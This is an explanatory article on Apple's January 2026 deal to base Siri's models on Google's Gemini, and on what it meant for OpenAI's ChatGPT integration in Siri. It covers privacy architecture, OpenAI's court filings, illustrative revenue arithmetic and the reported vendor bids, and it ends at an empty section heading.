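# Apple's Gemini deal and what it meant for OpenAI and ChatGPT in Siri

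## How an AI company's model reaches people through an iPhone

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement. Apple would build its next generation of AI models on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and use them to run a new version of Siri, the assistant on every iPhone. Since December 2024, iPhone owners had already been able to let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, so much of the press saw the deal as a setback for OpenAI. What, if anything, did OpenAI lose when Apple chose Gemini?

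"In Siri" covers two different arrangements. Google supplies technology that works underneath Siri, where users don't see it. OpenAI runs a chatbot under its own name, and Siri can hand questions to it. That option is still there in iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple released in September 2026. OpenAI also has an ordinary app that doesn't need Siri. Before the deal, the models underneath Siri were Apple's own, so Google took over work that Apple had been doing in-house. OpenAI didn't lose an existing contract for that work, though it may have missed the chance to win one.

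### Models and assistants

A model is the trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an answer. An assistant is the product a person talks to. It receives the request, gathers any other information the answer needs, such as the message on the screen or an old email, and sends it all to a model. It then reads the answer aloud, shows it, or uses it to carry out an action in another app. One assistant can use several models, and the company that owns it can replace them without changing the assistant's name.

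The product names are confusing because Google uses "Gemini" for both its models and its chatbot app. ChatGPT is an assistant, and the OpenAI models beneath it have other names, mostly beginning with "GPT". Apple's deal with Google gave it the models. The joint statement that Google (2026) published with Apple covers "Gemini models and cloud technology" and doesn't mention the chatbot.

Much of an assistant's usefulness depends on its access to the user's data and apps rather than on whose model it runs. Apple presented the rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, in June 2026. Its press release describes a "system orchestrator", software that connects Siri to an index of the user's content and a set of actions in apps, both of which stay on the device (Apple, 2026). An outside chatbot could have a better model and still lack access to the user's hotel booking from last month.

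Apple Intelligence is the company's label for the AI features across its phones, tablets and computers. Siri AI is one of them, and Apple (2026) announced several others on the same day in June. These features run on Apple Foundation Models. The current generation has five models, which Apple calls "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two are small enough to run on the device itself. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so most of it can stay in the phone's storage without taking up working memory. The other three, which run on servers, are a general-purpose model, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which is for complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software.

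Those servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple built because the bigger models don't fit on a phone and because sending personal messages to an ordinary data centre would undercut its privacy promises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone first checks that a server is running software Apple has published for inspection. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can open it. The server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the data. Apple's own administrators can't access the data, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

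Most of this is Apple's account of its own system, though outsiders can test a fair amount of it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design exceptional but pointed out an unavoidable weakness, which is that the server has to read a request unencrypted to answer it. That assessment predates the arrangement with Google. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, the first time Apple has put Private Cloud Compute in another company's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software there and that its devices will refuse any server running code Apple has not approved. In June 2026 Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections on Google's machines, over what it called a summer preview period.

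### Three places for an outside company

A frontier model vendor (a company that develops and sells access to the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) can reach iPhone users in three ways. It can supply the model that powers Siri, provide a named chatbot that Siri passes some requests to, or offer a separate app.

| | Supplier beneath the assistant | Named chatbot inside the assistant | Separate app |
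|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemini technology in Siri AI | ChatGPT as a Siri extension | The ChatGPT app |
| Brand the user sees | Siri | Siri, then ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Who receives the request | The phone alone, or Private Cloud Compute | Siri, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who can charge the user | Apple; the supplier bills Apple | OpenAI, for its paid plans | OpenAI, sometimes with a commission to Apple |
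| Who can remove the company | Apple | Apple or the user | Apple or the user |

An example from Apple's press release for Siri AI can illustrate all three. A user gets a text about a potluck with friends, works out with Siri what to bring, and adds a recipe to the Notes app.

**Supplier.** Suppose a user has a friend's message about a potluck open and asks Siri what to bring. Siri AI reads the message off the screen and gives it and the question to one of the Apple Foundation Models, on the phone or on a server. Siri makes a suggestion, the user picks a lentil salad, and Siri puts the recipe into Notes. Google's technology helped produce the answer, but the user saw only Siri. Apple's press release doesn't mention Google or Gemini, and the credit is in technical posts that few iPhone owners will open. If Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes, Google also learns nothing about the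 potluck, even when the request runs on a machine in a Google building.

That leaves Google with one customer, Apple, which was expected to pay roughly $1 billion, according to late-2025 reports cited by the trade publication Marketing Dive. Users have no setting to change the supplier, but Apple can change it. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri-Unterbau* that in September 2026 a developer who goes by "pdfu" found two separate mechanisms in the code of iOS 27. One lets an app add its own extension to Siri, and the other swaps out the server model that Siri AI uses. Neither was open to outside developers. The code suggests that Apple's engineers built Siri AI so that its model supplier could be replaced, though it doesn't prove that Apple plans to replace anybody.

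**Named chatbot.** If the same user prefers ChatGPT, they must first turn on its extension in Settings, where it is off by default, and then ask for it in Siri AI: "Ask ChatGPT what to bring to a potluck for eight." The exchange is labeled with ChatGPT's name, and the question leaves Apple's systems. OpenAI receives the request and any attachment, along with the time zone, country, language, device type, feature in use and rough location, but not the IP address.

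How OpenAI may use the data it receives depends on whether the user is signed in to ChatGPT. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* bars OpenAI from training models on requests made without an account, and from storing them unless the law requires it. If the user is signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and it may save the conversation and train models on it. Subscribers can also use their paid ChatGPT features through Siri, and Apple's terms cover people who upgrade their ChatGPT plan from an Apple device. Requests made without an account use OpenAI's computing time and bring in no direct revenue, though some of these users may later sign up.

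The user can turn the extension off again, and a parent can block it on a child's phone. Apple has more power than either, though it is less visible, because it sets the rules for when Siri can use ChatGPT. The older Siri offered to send a request to ChatGPT when it judged that ChatGPT might do better. In Siri AI, the user must ask for ChatGPT first, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* and OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. ChatGPT is still available through Siri, but it now receives questions there only from people who already had it in mind.

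With a **separate app**, the user leaves the message, opens ChatGPT and types the question. The app doesn't know about the friend's text unless the user pastes it in or adds a screenshot, and the recipe probably gets into Notes by copy and paste. This is clumsier, but OpenAI deals with the user directly, under its own name and design and on its own terms, and has a subscription to sell. Biswas tried ChatGPT inside the test version of the new Siri app in August 2026 and, in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, described finding it handy for quick questions but going back to OpenAI's own app for longer work.

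Apple controls even the app's distribution, since people install it from Apple's App Store and Apple can remove it. Apple also charges a commission on digital purchases made through the store, which is a real cost for a company that relies on monthly subscriptions. Apple and the games company Epic have long fought over how much Apple may charge when an app sends customers elsewhere to pay. Apple took the dispute to the US Supreme Court in September 2026, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*.

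### What a default is worth

Supplying the assistant and being a chatbot inside it are both forms of device distribution, which means reaching people through what is built into their phone or computer rather than through an app or website they seek out. Being built in is weaker than being the default, which is the service a device uses when the user has chosen nothing else. Siri is the default in the Siri app. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, showed how to switch to ChatGPT, but Biswas found that the test software returned to Siri with each new conversation and whenever the user closed and reopened the app. It had no setting to make ChatGPT permanent. So ChatGPT is built into the device without being the default for anything, while Google's models work behind a default that carries Apple's name.

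The best evidence of what a default can be worth comes from web search. Searches typed into Safari, the iPhone's browser, go to Google unless the user has picked another search engine in the settings, and Google pays Apple for this. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Payments to Apple Reached $20 Billion in 2022, Cue Says* (2024) reports that Google paid $20 billion for 2022, based on documents from the US Justice Department's lawsuit against Google for monopolising search. (Eddy Cue runs Apple's services business.) Both companies had tried to keep the figure secret, which is some reason to trust it.

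Google's own economics expert, Kevin Murphy, accidentally revealed a second figure during the trial when he testified that Apple gets 36% of what Google earns from search advertising in Safari. Nylen (2023) reported the testimony and the reaction of Google's lawyer in *Google's lawyer cringes in court when expert reveals confidential revenue figure*. If the 36% share accounts for the whole payment, the two figures together put revenue from Safari searches at about $56 billion in 2022, of which Google kept about $36 billion. Google was willing to give Apple more than a third of the revenue to be the default search engine, even though iPhone users could switch at any time.

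The court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search but let it keep paying partners like Apple, and the permission also covers generative AI products. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that US antitrust enforcers have asked an appeals court to reverse that part of the ruling. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

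The $20 billion is a poor guide to the Gemini deal, in which Apple reportedly pays Google. Google can sell advertising on the page that a Safari search opens, but a Siri AI answer appears on an Apple screen, without Google's name and with nothing for Google to sell, so Google wants a fee for the work. For assistants, the closest equivalent to the Safari default would be the right to answer, under one's own name, every request from an iPhone owner who has chosen nothing else. Apple kept that right for Siri rather than giving it to Google or OpenAI.

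## June 2024 to summer 2025: ChatGPT inside Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and in December it released the feature with iOS 18.2, an iPhone software update. OpenAI hoped the feature would bring in billions of dollars a year, but later said the results had looked disappointing within about a month. Even if the Gemini deal ended the ChatGPT integration, OpenAI would lose only what the integration had been worth.

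### What the two companies agreed

In Apple's own tests, ChatGPT was 25% more accurate than Siri and could answer 30% more questions, according to Digital Trends. Bloomberg reported the results in 2024. Apple had concerns about OpenAI's privacy standards from the beginning but went ahead with the integration to gain time for its own AI work, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Considers Legal Action Against Apple Over ChatGPT Integration* (2026), a summary of later Bloomberg reporting.

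Apple pitched the deal to OpenAI, according to Tech Brew, as a way to put ChatGPT in front of hundreds of millions of iPhone users, whom OpenAI could then turn into paying subscribers. Neither company paid the other at launch. Apple would take a share of the subscription revenue from the integration, but neither company has published the rate.

The deal involved no payment up front, and OpenAI carried most of the risk. It had to pay for the computing behind every answer, whether or not the user ever bought anything. Even if nobody subscribed, Apple still got, for free, something better to offer when Siri couldn't answer.

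OpenAI also asked for two years of exclusivity, but Apple refused, as MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026) reported. The contract left Apple free to add other products with the same function, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026), and Apple had said publicly that it meant to offer a choice of models eventually. According to a Chinese account of the court papers, 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), OpenAI's executives worried that Apple would move quickly to find another AI partner and that OpenAI would lose its head start with Apple's customers. OpenAI therefore knew that a competitor might follow it into the iPhone, and it had no guaranteed period in which to win people over first.

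### From a question to an answer

If an iPhone owner asked Siri in early 2025 to plan three days in Lisbon with small children, several conditions had to be met before the question reached ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT integration was part of Apple Intelligence, which ran only on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 models, and iPads and Macs with powerful enough Apple chips. The standard iPhone 15 couldn't run it, although it was less than a year and a half old. Apple Intelligence also worked only in English at that point, and iPhone owners in the European Union had to wait for it until the spring.

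The owner also had to turn ChatGPT on in Settings but did not need to install the ChatGPT app, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Wants to Break Up With Apple Over Unfruitful Siri Integration*. Turning it on took more than one step, which MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) called a layer of friction.

If Siri then determines that ChatGPT would help with the Lisbon trip, it asks the user for permission to send the question. According to OpenAI's help page *Apple Intelligence*, the user can skip this confirmation by starting the request with "Ask ChatGPT" or by turning off "Confirm ChatGPT Requests" on the ChatGPT page in Settings. Siri still asks every time before sending a file, such as a PDF of the hotel booking.

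Once the user agrees, Siri sends the question to OpenAI with any attachment and a few details about the device and its location. ChatGPT's answer then appears inside Siri.

Users don't need a ChatGPT account, but OpenAI can train its models on their conversations only if they have linked one. Apple said in court in 2025 that not all Siri requests lead to ChatGPT prompts that OpenAI can train on, even among people who have a suitable device and have opted in, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) reported. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the integration was also supposed to coax people into a paid plan through Settings.

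ChatGPT also appeared in a few other Apple features. Writing Tools, which edits text in any app, gained a Compose option that sent a description to ChatGPT and returned a draft. Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about whatever the camera is pointing at, could send a picture to ChatGPT. Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, added ChatGPT's image styles in September 2025. All of these were optional, and a person could use an iPhone without ever opening them.

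### How well it worked

The permission prompt could have been valuable to OpenAI, because it showed ChatGPT's name to people who hadn't thought of asking for it, but it seems to have worked unevenly. In a MacRumors forum thread, *Shouldn't Siri hand over to ChatGPT instead of displaying web search results*, users discussed why Siri wasn't handing questions over. One quoted Apple's guide, which describes the prompt, and another got around the problem by starting every request with "ChatGPT". MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's May 2026 report on OpenAI's grievances, says that Siri users must say or type the word "ChatGPT" to get an answer from the chatbot at all.

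The complaint doesn't match Apple's and OpenAI's instructions for iOS 18. It may be exaggerated, or Siri may have offered ChatGPT so rarely that the prompt made little difference in practice. A forum thread can't show how often Siri made the offer, and Apple, which wrote the rule, has published no figures.

TidBITS's *Functional and Conceptual Pitfalls in Siri’s ChatGPT Integration* also criticized the mismatch between Siri and ChatGPT. Siri could carry out commands, but it handled them one at a time and didn't keep track of the conversation, so a user whose request went wrong had to stop it and start again. ChatGPT could hold a conversation but couldn't carry out commands. Someone planning a trip might want to discuss which museums suit a four-year-old and then set a reminder to book tickets, but would have to remember which assistant could do what.

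The handover was also slow. In a June 2025 comparison, the Apple analyst Gene Munster gave ChatGPT an A and Siri an F. Adding ChatGPT to Siri improved the results, but the combination took 5 to 10 seconds on average, according to MacDailyNews' *Gene Munster’s grades* (2025). That is a long wait for a spoken reply, especially when the user could open the ChatGPT app instead.

OpenAI reportedly saw the same problem. iClarified wrote that Siri confined ChatGPT's answers to small windows, and that OpenAI's internal studies found users heavily preferred the separate app. Executives reportedly worried that the limited version was hurting ChatGPT's reputation. OpenAI hasn't published the studies, so it isn't clear whom it asked or what it compared. The finding is still plausible, because the app offered fuller answers and a proper conversation. People who already liked ChatGPT had little reason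 to reach it through Siri, and newcomers first had to find the option in Settings.

### What OpenAI had hoped for

When Apple and OpenAI made the deal, Apple reportedly compared the opportunity to its Safari search agreement with Google. OpenAI's executives expected a prominent place within Siri and billions of dollars in subscription revenue ahead of a stock market listing, according to iClarified. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had hoped for "billions of dollars per year" and had wanted ChatGPT in more of Apple's apps.

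The comparison with Safari overstates the Siri deal's value to OpenAI. Google is the default in Safari, whereas iPhone owners had to turn ChatGPT on. Google also earns advertising money from searches straight away. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2024, so OpenAI earned nothing from an answer in Siri unless the user later bought a subscription. Even if Siri had sent ChatGPT as many questions as Safari sends Google, OpenAI would probably have earned much less from them.

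OpenAI may have accepted because it didn't know exactly what it was getting. A source told Bloomberg that Apple wouldn't give OpenAI's executives details of the integration and said that OpenAI "needs to take a leap of faith and trust us", as quoted by Tech Brew. An unnamed OpenAI executive also complained that Apple had not "even made an honest effort".

These accounts come from people on OpenAI's side, who spoke anonymously in May 2026 while the company was considering legal action against Apple. They had reason to exaggerate what Apple promised and understate what it did. Apple declined to comment on the dispute. Both sides may also be telling the truth. Apple could have mentioned Safari as an example of how valuable a place on the iPhone can be, without promising OpenAI a comparable one, and OpenAI could have taken the example as a forecast for its own deal.

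### What OpenAI told a Texas court

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the results on 23 September 2026 in a federal court in Texas, while defending the arrangement against an antitrust suit by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The *Financial Times* was the first to describe the court papers.

OpenAI said that in 2024 it had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and brand, along with more subscriptions from people using Apple Intelligence. A month after the December launch, the integration seemed to be off to a slow start, and OpenAI lowered its forecast of how many extra weekly active users (people who use ChatGPT at least once a week) it would bring. By the summer of 2025 the company regarded the integration as "dramatically underperforming", and elsewhere in the papers it used the phrase "persistently underperforming". MacDailyNews and InternetUA reported that OpenAI particularly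 blamed the friction of the opt-in process.

The public version of the papers doesn't give the number of people who used ChatGPT in Siri. Letem světem Applem's *OpenAI je zklamaná ze zájmu uživatelů Siri o ChatGPT* (2026) noted that OpenAI had blacked out large parts of the document, apparently including the usage figures. "Underperforming" is hard to interpret without those figures or OpenAI's forecast, which is also secret. If OpenAI had expected 100 million extra weekly users and got 20 million, for example, it could fairly have called that a dramatic failure, even though most companies would have been very pleased with the result. Some of the press coverage overlooked this. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* summarised OpenAI as alleging that barely anyone was using Apple Intelligence. That is a broader claim, and if true, it would put much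 of the blame on Apple's product rather than on the switch in Settings.

OpenAI also had a strong motive to play down the integration. SpaceXAI argued that the deal had shut out competing chatbots, and a feature that few people used can't have shut out many. The title of *Propadák jako alibi?* (Homola, 2026), Czech for "A flop as an alibi?", suggests this motive. *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asking the court to rule in its favour before a trial. OpenAI also no longer had to avoid offending Apple. Apple had sued it in July, and nine days before the papers became public, Musk's companies had resolved their claims against Apple but continued their case against OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026).

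The summer 2025 verdict comes from a sentence TechRadar quoted, in which OpenAI said that the failure was clear "by the time" Musk's company filed its complaint. *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition* (Liedtke, 2025) dates that complaint to 25 August 2025. This timing suited OpenAI's defence because it implied that the suit was already out of date when it was filed. The claim may still be accurate, but it doesn't establish when anyone inside OpenAI reached that view.

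The lowered forecast from January 2025 is better evidence. OpenAI changed it about seven months before the suit, when it had no case to defend and presumably wanted the integration to succeed. The change is also a specific event that SpaceXAI's lawyers could check against OpenAI's records. OpenAI's complaints in May 2026 also suggest weak results, but poor results again suited the company, which wanted to show that Apple had let it down. Together with the slow handover and the hidden switch, this evidence makes it likely that the integration disappointed OpenAI. How small the integration was in absolute terms remains unknown.

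OpenAI also argued in court, less convincingly, that the integration hadn't unfairly strengthened its position, because its market share had fallen over the period as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's chatbot Grok gained users, according to 凤凰网. But its share might have fallen faster without the integration. ChatGPT was also still growing in absolute terms, from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to about 700 million in August 2025, by OpenAI's public counts. If OpenAI's account of the integration is right, little of that growth came from Siri.

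### How a billion iPhones can yield few subscribers

The funnel below, a series of steps at each of which some people drop out, helps show how a place on so many phones could bring in so little. Apple and OpenAI have not released the real percentages, so these are round numbers chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. The price is $20 a month, which OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid plan. The 30% is Apple's usual App Store commission in a subscriber's first year, which may not be the rate in this deal.

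| Step | Illustrative assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones in use | A round number | 1 billion |
| Phones that can run Apple Intelligence, in a supported language and country | 15% of those | 150 million |
| Owners who turn on ChatGPT | 10% of those | 15 million |
| Owners who start paying for ChatGPT because of it | 2% of those | 300,000 |
| Subscription revenue in a year | $20 a month each | $72 million |
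| Apple's cut | 30% | $21.6 million |
| Left for OpenAI | 70% | $50.4 million |

On these assumptions, only three in every 10,000 iPhones produce a new subscriber, and OpenAI keeps about $50 million a year before computing costs. If the other 14.7 million people who turned ChatGPT on each ask it five questions a week through Siri, OpenAI provides about 3.8 billion free answers a year. Those answers would cost it about $4 million at a tenth of a cent each, or about $38 million at one cent each, which is three-quarters of the $50 million.

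On the same numbers, OpenAI was far from making "billions". It would keep $168 a year from each subscriber, so it would need about 6 million new subscribers to make $1 billion. That is only 4% of everyone with a suitable phone, but it is 40% of the people who turned the feature on, and hardly any free product persuades 40% of its users to pay. To make $2 billion, OpenAI would need nearly 80% of the people who turned it on to subscribe.

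If ChatGPT had been on from the start for all 150 million owners of suitable phones, and 2% of them had subscribed, OpenAI would have kept about $504 million, ten times the original result. That overstates the gain, because people who look for a switch in Settings are keener than people who find a feature already on. If only 0.5% of the larger group had subscribed, OpenAI would have kept $126 million, still two and a half times the original result. OpenAI therefore had good reason to resent the opt-in, but the opt-in can't explain the whole gap between what OpenAI hoped for and what it got.

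The number of suitable iPhones would have grown as people bought newer phones. Doubling it to 300 million, with nothing else changed, would double OpenAI's share to about $101 million. Reaching billions requires removing most of the steps between owning an iPhone and subscribing. If all one billion iPhones had ChatGPT switched on and 2% of the owners subscribed, OpenAI would keep $3.4 billion a year. A hope of "billions" makes sense as the result of this kind of calculation, which goes almost directly from the number of iPhones in the world to the number of subscribers.

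The table leaves out anyone who first used ChatGPT in Siri, then downloaded the app and subscribed months later on OpenAI's website. Apple would get no commission on that sale, and OpenAI might never connect it with Siri. Such sales are roughly what a "halo effect" would look like, and they would make the integration worth more than the table suggests. The table also counts only new subscribers. People who already paid for ChatGPT and linked their accounts to Siri may have been among the integration's heaviest users, but they brought OpenAI no extra subscription revenue.

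Musk's company reached a large number in much the same way as OpenAI's hopeful executives, but to show harm rather than profit. According to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, Apple objected in its 2025 response that the calculations seemed to assume that ChatGPT had exclusive access to every Siri request from every Apple device, including models too old to run the feature, and that OpenAI could train on all those requests.

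## 2025 to January 2026: how Apple came to choose Gemini

In early 2025, while OpenAI was cutting its forecast for ChatGPT in Siri, Apple was having trouble with its own part of the assistant. It had promised a Siri that could use personal information about its user to act across apps. In March it postponed that version, and over the rest of the year it talked to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about running Siri on one of their models.

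Most public information about those talks comes from one reporter, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, and his anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated his reports, so a claim that appears in ten places may still have a single origin. Apple and Google's own joint statement was two short paragraphs long.

### Why Apple's own Siri wasn't ready

When Apple presented the personalised Siri in June 2024, one of its examples was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explained that to answer well, Siri has to search the owner's private email and messages, work out that the question is about a current trip and not one from 2019, and look up that flight's status. It also has to be right every time, because somebody may drive to the airport based on the answer.

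Apple's version was wrong too often. At an internal meeting, Siri's then chief, Robby Walker, told staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a report by Gurman that Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quoted. Requests with several steps make such figures easy to reach. If the flight question takes three steps and each goes right 93% of the time, the whole thing works about 80% of the time. At 87% a step, it works about two-thirds of the time. (Apple has published no such step-by-step rates.)

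On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted in a statement to Axios that the features would take "longer than we thought" and would come "in the coming year" (*Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). It later said this meant 2026. Apple had already used the missing features to market the iPhone 16, which led to a $250 million class-action settlement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*.

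Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in a June 2025 interview (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*). He said Apple had two designs for the new Siri. The first was working before the 2024 presentation, and Apple expected to release it by December or, failing that, the spring. Months of work didn't make it reliable enough, so Apple moved to the second design, which extended the new approach to all of Siri. That version was running inside Apple by the time of the interview, but not well enough for Federighi to give a release date.

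Federighi blamed the way Siri's parts fit together and didn't fault Apple's models. Within three weeks, Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering replacing those models.

### The talks with three vendors

Apple had approached Anthropic and OpenAI first. It asked each to train a model that Apple could test on its own cloud servers, according to a Bloomberg report of 30 June 2025, which the South China Morning Post ran as *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI*. The talks were at an early stage, and Apple was still developing a Siri based on its own models.

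Federighi and Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, were increasingly open to using an outside model. *Apple's Surprising AI Strategy for Siri Reportedly Includes OpenAI or Anthropic* (Abdullahi, 2025), which summarised the same report, said that some Apple engineers took this as a sign that the company had lost confidence in their work, and that at least one senior researcher had recently left.

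Google entered the reported talks later. Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025), published on 22 August, said that Apple had recently approached Google and that Google had started training a model for Apple's servers. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri* said that Apple was building two versions of Siri at once, one code-named Linwood that used Apple's models and one code-named Glenwood that used outside technology.

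The pending ruling in the search monopoly case against Google had reportedly delayed a deal between Apple and Google, according to 9to5Mac's *Google closer to powering new Siri and Apple’s AI search tool*. On 2 September 2025 the judge let Google keep paying Apple for its place in Safari. A day later Gurman reported that the two companies had formally agreed that week to test a Google model for Siri. Apple was also still testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

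By early November Gurman was reporting that Apple had settled on Google. Here is what his reports contained about each vendor's bid:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.5 billion a year in one report, "several billion" in another | About $1 billion a year | No figure reported |
| Quality in Apple's tests | Ahead of Google | Behind Anthropic, by an unknown margin | Tested, but no ranking against Google reported |
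| Privacy | A version for Apple's own servers | A version for Apple's own servers | A version for Apple's own servers, though Apple reportedly had doubts about OpenAI's privacy practices |

The lower of Anthropic's two reported prices comes from a Bloomberg report, which APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* repeated by way of CNET. The higher one comes from Gurman's remarks on a podcast in January 2026, which MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) reported. Gurman said that Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Anthropic's model, Claude, but that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" and wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for three years.

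Both figures could be true if Anthropic's price started at $1.5 billion and doubled each year. Apple would then have paid $6 billion in the third year and $10.5 billion over the three years, compared with about $3 billion for Google. This is a guess, since nobody has published Anthropic's offer, but Google was cheaper on either figure.

Gurman also reported that Google made more sense financially, partly because of its existing search relationship with Apple. Gruber (2025), who writes Daring Fireball, disagreed with readers who concluded that Apple had settled for second best. Gruber thought the leading models were all close to one another, while Siri was at least two generations behind them. Gruber compared the choice to one between a Mercedes and a BMW, in which the buyer slightly prefers the Mercedes but gets a far better price on the BMW. Gruber was judging from everyday use of the chatbots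 and hadn't seen Apple's tests. Still, if the vendors differed much less from one another than from Siri, price was a reasonable way to choose between them.

Privacy probably mattered less in Apple's choice between the bidders. Apple wanted a model it could run on its own servers whoever supplied it, so none of the three would have received users' requests. The doubts about OpenAI might have made it less attractive as a long-term partner, but no report says they were why it didn't get this contract.

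### What Apple and Google announced

The statement that Google and Apple published on 12 January 2026 is short enough to take phrase by phrase.

The companies committed to a "multi-year collaboration" without giving an end date. Bloomberg had reported in November that Apple saw Google's technology as an interim solution until its own models were good enough. A contract of several years doesn't rule that out, but it suggests Apple didn't expect to catch up soon.

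Under the January wording, the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". This was a broader role than the November reports had described. In those reports, Gemini would plan how to carry out complicated requests and summarise information within Siri, while some of Siri's other features would stay on Apple's models.

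"Based on" could mean either that Apple runs Gemini with light changes or that it uses Gemini to build its own models. DeepLearning.AI's *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a report by The Information that Apple would fine-tune Google's models, which means training them further on examples of the work Apple wants done. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors on 29 January that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff" but that they should think of the personalised Siri as a collaboration with Google. MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026) has his full remarks.

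Apple had determined "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the "most capable foundation" for its models. But Anthropic reportedly did better in Apple's tests. Google may have overtaken Anthropic after those tests, since it released a new generation, Gemini 3, in November 2025. Or "foundation" may cover more than the quality of a model's answers, such as how far Apple could adapt the model and how much computing Google could supply. Price may also have played a part, since companies rarely announce that they picked a supplier because it was cheaper. PYMNTS's *Apple Signals AI Will Power Payments Security and Growth* reported that when an analyst asked Cook why Apple had chosen Google and whether the deal had a revenue component like the one in search, Cook repeated the phrase about capability.

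Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". In November Bloomberg had described the plan as using Apple's own servers. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* mentioned in January that a more capable model due later in the year might run on Google's servers, and Apple later extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres.

The companies also promised "a more personalized Siri coming this year". Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Apple showed it in June.

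Washington Examiner's *Google and Apple partner to power Siri with Gemini AI* (2026) noted that the companies gave neither the price nor the exact length of the agreement. Cook declined to provide them on the investor call ("we're not releasing the details of that"). The companies also didn't mention exclusivity, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Apple was free to hire a second supplier for the same work.

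The statement doesn't mention OpenAI. Apple said separately that the deal wouldn't affect the ChatGPT integration, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026). That assurance covered an existing feature and didn't address whether Apple had ever wanted OpenAI for the larger job.

### Where the $1 billion comes from

Reports usually put the deal at about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Both figures come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (5 November 2025), which cited "people with knowledge of the matter". They describe the agreement while the companies were still finalising it. Neither Apple nor Google has confirmed either figure.

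The model would be eight times the size of the 150-billion-parameter model Apple was using, according to Android Authority. More parameters generally let a model learn more, but eight times as many don't make it eight times as good, and they make it more expensive to run.

The *Financial Times* provided some separate support for the price in January. A person familiar with the agreement told the paper that it would be a cloud computing contract and could lead to Apple paying "several billion dollars to Google over time". 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* took this as rough confirmation of $1 billion a year. The two figures are compatible, but nobody can convert "several billion" into an annual figure without knowing the length of the contract. The $5 billion in some headlines is weaker evidence because it is an estimate by the analyst Gene Munster,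 as MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026) explained.

Even at the high end, the deal cost Apple little compared with what companies spend to build their own frontier models. Apple spent $12.7 billion on property, plant and equipment of every kind in its 2025 financial year. MacRumors compared that with the roughly $90 billion a year it expected Google to spend. A former Apple executive told the *Financial Times* that the deal was "a necessary byproduct" of Apple's decision not to "go big" on AI investment as its competitors had. On this view, the delay to Siri was only the immediate reason Apple turned to another company's model, and the underlying reason was its choice, years earlier, not to match its rivals' spending.

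### Did OpenAI lose the contract or turn it down?

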